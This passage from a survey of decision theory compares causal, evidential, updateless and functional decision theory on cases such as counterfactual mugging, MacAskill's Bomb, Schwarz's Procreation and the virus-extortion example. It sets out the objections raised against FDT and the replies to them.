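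Updateless CDT recommends two-boxing if the forecast came before anything the agent's policy could affect. In Meacham's example, the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. The contents of the box are therefore already fixed when the agent forms any beliefs, so updateless CDT still recommends two-boxing even when it evaluates policies using the agent's first beliefs.

Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example in which a researcher obtains an artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay.

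An updateless CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect the code the researcher already has, so it keeps the option of paying. If it is certain that the researcher expects payment, it would even give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten, because refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. An FDT agent treats the researcher's forecast as depending on the same procedure it is now running, so it refuses to pay.

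Timing also matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose someone will copy an agent and make the two copies play against each other. If the agent sets its policy before the copying, the policy affects both players, and CDT recommends cooperating. If the twin already exists, the agent's policy can't affect the twin's, and updateless CDT recommends defecting.

This kind of failure can occur without a predictor or an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that the others follow CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the other nine to. They have nothing to observe before choosing, so updateless choice doesn't help. People who know that they all follow FDT will vote, because they treat the ten choices as outputs of the same procedure.

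### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent problem and the hitchhiker case, an agent with the better policy usually ends up better off than one without it. This does not hold in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described online in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she forecasts that they would have paid after tails. She explains all this, says that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

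EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying costs $100 and is neither a cause nor a sign of any benefit. Before the toss, and assuming that the forecast is certain to be right, the policies compare as follows:

V(paying after tails) = 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

V(refusing after tails) = 0

Updateless EDT and FDT recommend paying. So does updateless CDT, if the agent's policy helps cause the forecast.

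The argument for paying is that the agent would have gladly committed to it before the toss. Someone who made a bet on those terms and lost would owe the $100, and an agent disposed to pay would win the $10,000 if the coin landed the other way, just as if they had signed a contract. One reply is that the agent never made a bet. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because they were going to pay, but the person who pays here gets nothing and knows that the coin did not land the way that would have won them the $10,000. Paying makes sense only if agents should still give weight to possibilities they have ruled out.

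Meacham considers a general form of this complaint, that agents should do what seems reasonable given their current beliefs, not their initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current beliefs, he says, the complaint is circular. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent already does what is reasonable. He thinks we should judge the theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct. This is a fair answer, but it makes cases like counterfactual mugging important evidence, and many people intuitively think the agent should keep the $100.

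### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb problem, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast their choice. She would put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and leave Left empty if she forecast Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She wrote in a note that she had forecast Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

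EDT and CDT recommend taking Right, while FDT recommends taking Left unless burning to death is extremely bad. If burning to death is as bad as losing b dollars, a policy of taking Left even on seeing the bomb has an expected loss of b/10²⁴ dollars, because someone with that policy finds a bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake. A policy of taking Right loses about $100, so Left is the better policy unless b is greater than 10²⁶.

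MacAskill argues that this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain what each action will lead to should choose the one with the best result. He considers FDT's advice here much less plausible than the worst advice of either EDT or CDT.

Demski replies that the objection is like criticizing a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. Almost everyone who would take Left finds it empty and saves $100. Demski also thinks a decision problem should come with a procedure for putting agents into it, so that we can judge a theory by how its followers do in all the cases the procedure produces. By this standard, the agent who finds the bomb is one of the extremely rare followers who lose.

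This answers the objection that FDT's followers do badly, but it doesn't give the agent looking at the bomb, who already knows they are the rare loser, a reason to take Left and burn. Someone who one-boxes on seeing both transparent boxes full also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, though they lose only $1,000, so they can't use the principle to reject Left without giving up one-boxing. They could still regard Bomb as a reason to reconsider one-boxing.

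Another commenter points out that the story doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the agent's response to seeing a bomb didn't affect the forecast, and updateless decision theory also recommends Right. If it saw a bomb, agents who see one can't tell whether they are real or simulated. Someone who cares only about the person they are now would choose Right, since a simulation loses nothing by it and a real person avoids being burned. The commenter says Dai's theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The theory may therefore suit an artificial agent designed without such selfishness better than it suits people.

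The dispute over MacAskill's essay continues. Online posts that link to it include *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025), *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026).

### Does FDT change the question?

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT replaces the question an agent faces with a different one. The agent wants to know what would happen if they took an action, but under FDT they ask what would happen if FDT recommended it. The answers can differ. In the threat to publish, refusing looks good under FDT because a follower of FDT who would refuse probably never receives the threat. But if the agent were to refuse, they would have received the threat.

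In Schwarz's version, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing similar will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this advice insane, since the agent can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that defenders of FDT would accept.

His case Procreation involves another person's choice. An agent is sure that having children would make them miserable, but would rather live miserably than never have existed. They believe that their father faced the same choice and probably followed FDT. Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to them, a life with children 10, and never existing 0. If FDT recommended not having children, there would be a 95% chance that the father had none:

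F(having children) = 10

F(not having children) = 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5

FDT recommends having children. Yet the agent already exists, and would get 100 by not having any.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. If Procreation is unfair because the father's choice also matters, then the prisoner's dilemma with a twin is unfair because the twin's choice matters, yet they count that problem as a success for FDT. If the twin's choice is acceptable because it depends on the agent's decision procedure, then so is the father's, and Procreation is fair too. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz adds that a follower of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff depends on what is already in the box.

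Schwarz asks why the agent in this problem doesn't suppose that they are the kind of person who takes a certain action. This supposition is possible, and being that kind of person would have no effect on the agent's father. But it would have no effect on an existing twin either, so on a causal reading the supposition doesn't support FDT's argument for cooperation.

Schwarz and MacAskill both think CDT can explain what is attractive about FDT. Schwarz says an engineer could build an agent that follows CDT but has different desires. An agent too proud to give in to threats will refuse to pay, and one that cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as its own has reason to stay silent. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to dispositions as well as actions, so that someone can have the best disposition and still act irrationally when that disposition leads them to cooperate. Demski responds that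 if CDT can evaluate dispositions, it can also evaluate the output of an algorithm for a given input. In Bomb, the best output is "Left", so there is still a disagreement about whether the best action, disposition or output should determine what the agent does.

### What would follow from a different output?

Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT lacks a full account of what would be true if a decision procedure had a different output. Such an account is hard to give because it is mathematically impossible for a fixed function to have a different output on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out what depends on a decision procedure's output perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

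MacDermott and colleagues compare what the three theories require agents to find out. Followers of EDT can watch similar agents and record how their choices correlate with outcomes. Followers of CDT could, in principle, run an experiment that assigns actions at random. But no one can yet say, even in principle, how followers of FDT could discover the dependences they need.

Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they freely derive contradictions from it. If agents reason this way, they can infer from the false supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million. He adds that the agent's degrees of belief would then violate the ordinary laws of probability, because the agent would be certain of both basic arithmetic and something that contradicts it.

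Soares and Fallenstein show how this difficulty affects an actual procedure. Their version of updateless decision theory lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some policy leads to each. In the virus case, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The procedure finds a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, so it selects refusing.

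The procedure can give bad recommendations when it evaluates an agent that can do only one thing. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and that "Medium" and "High" would give better results. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". Since anything follows from a contradiction, it can then prove that outputting "Medium" leads to the best outcome, and it may recommend "Medium" even though "High" would do better. This doesn't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy, which would make the proof false.

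Being able to predict another player can also put an agent at a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. If not, they get nothing. Suppose one player is a human who knows that the other can predict them perfectly. The human writes 9. The other player foresees this, so the best it can do is write 1.

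MacAskill argues that the difficulty is more fundamental than missing mathematics, because there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one shows it. The two calculators are computing the same function if the minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. Whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm could likewise depend on how someone interprets her outputs.

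He also notes that many predictors don't simulate anyone. One might predict that Scots will one-box and the English will two-box, and be right more often than not. This prediction doesn't seem to depend on the agent's procedure, so FDT would recommend two-boxing. But the case for one-boxing never seemed to rely on how the predictor works. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against some very weak predictors, and suggests that in other cases a shared upbringing might connect an agent's reasoning to their compatriots'.

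Yudkowsky and Soares reply that reasoning about logically impossible alternatives, as FDT requires, can't be hopeless, because people already reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may be false and about how others predict them. They add that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where its followers consider actions they were never going to take. The comparison has some force, because CDT runs into trouble with Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws of nature. But the actions a follower of CDT considers are at least logically possible, while the alternatives in FDT are not. Updateless EDT avoids the problem because its formula uses only conditional probabilities.

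### Which earlier beliefs?

Every updateless theory needs a rule for how far back the agent should go. For a single problem, the natural starting point is just before the observation, but agents make observations all the time and could start earlier or later.

Meacham considers several choices of initial beliefs for cohesive decision theory. Using the first beliefs the agent ever had seems arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have if they had no evidence, though philosophers disagree about whether these are the same for everyone. He also mentions using the initial beliefs of an ideal person in the agent's situation.

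What Meacham's theory recommends can depend on the agent's initial beliefs. He describes a version of the transparent problem in which those beliefs already include what is in both boxes. One-boxing is then not evidence of a million even on the agent's initial beliefs, so the evidential version of the theory recommends two-boxing. If the agent instead learns the contents by looking, the theory recommends one-boxing, even though the two agents may have the same beliefs about the boxes when they choose.

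Choosing a policy as if from the beginning also means judging each policy on the assumption that the agent will follow it. Meacham admits that, under his theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar for the company and not drink, even if they expect to give in once there. Under ordinary EDT and CDT, the agent can take that expectation into account and stay home.

Mathematical facts raise a further problem. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. She asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays $10,000 if it is even and she predicts that the agent would have paid had it been odd. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half, and so prefers a policy of paying. If they then calculate that the digit is odd, paying is still the better policy according to their earlier beliefs. But an ideal reasoner with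 no evidence about the world would already know every digit of π, and would see no chance of winning the $10,000. An agent who uses Meacham's preferred starting point should therefore refuse if it includes all of mathematics, and pay if it includes only what they knew before calculating the digit. The agent can't settle this by asking which starting point looks best now, because they already know that the digit is odd, and by that standard they should refuse.
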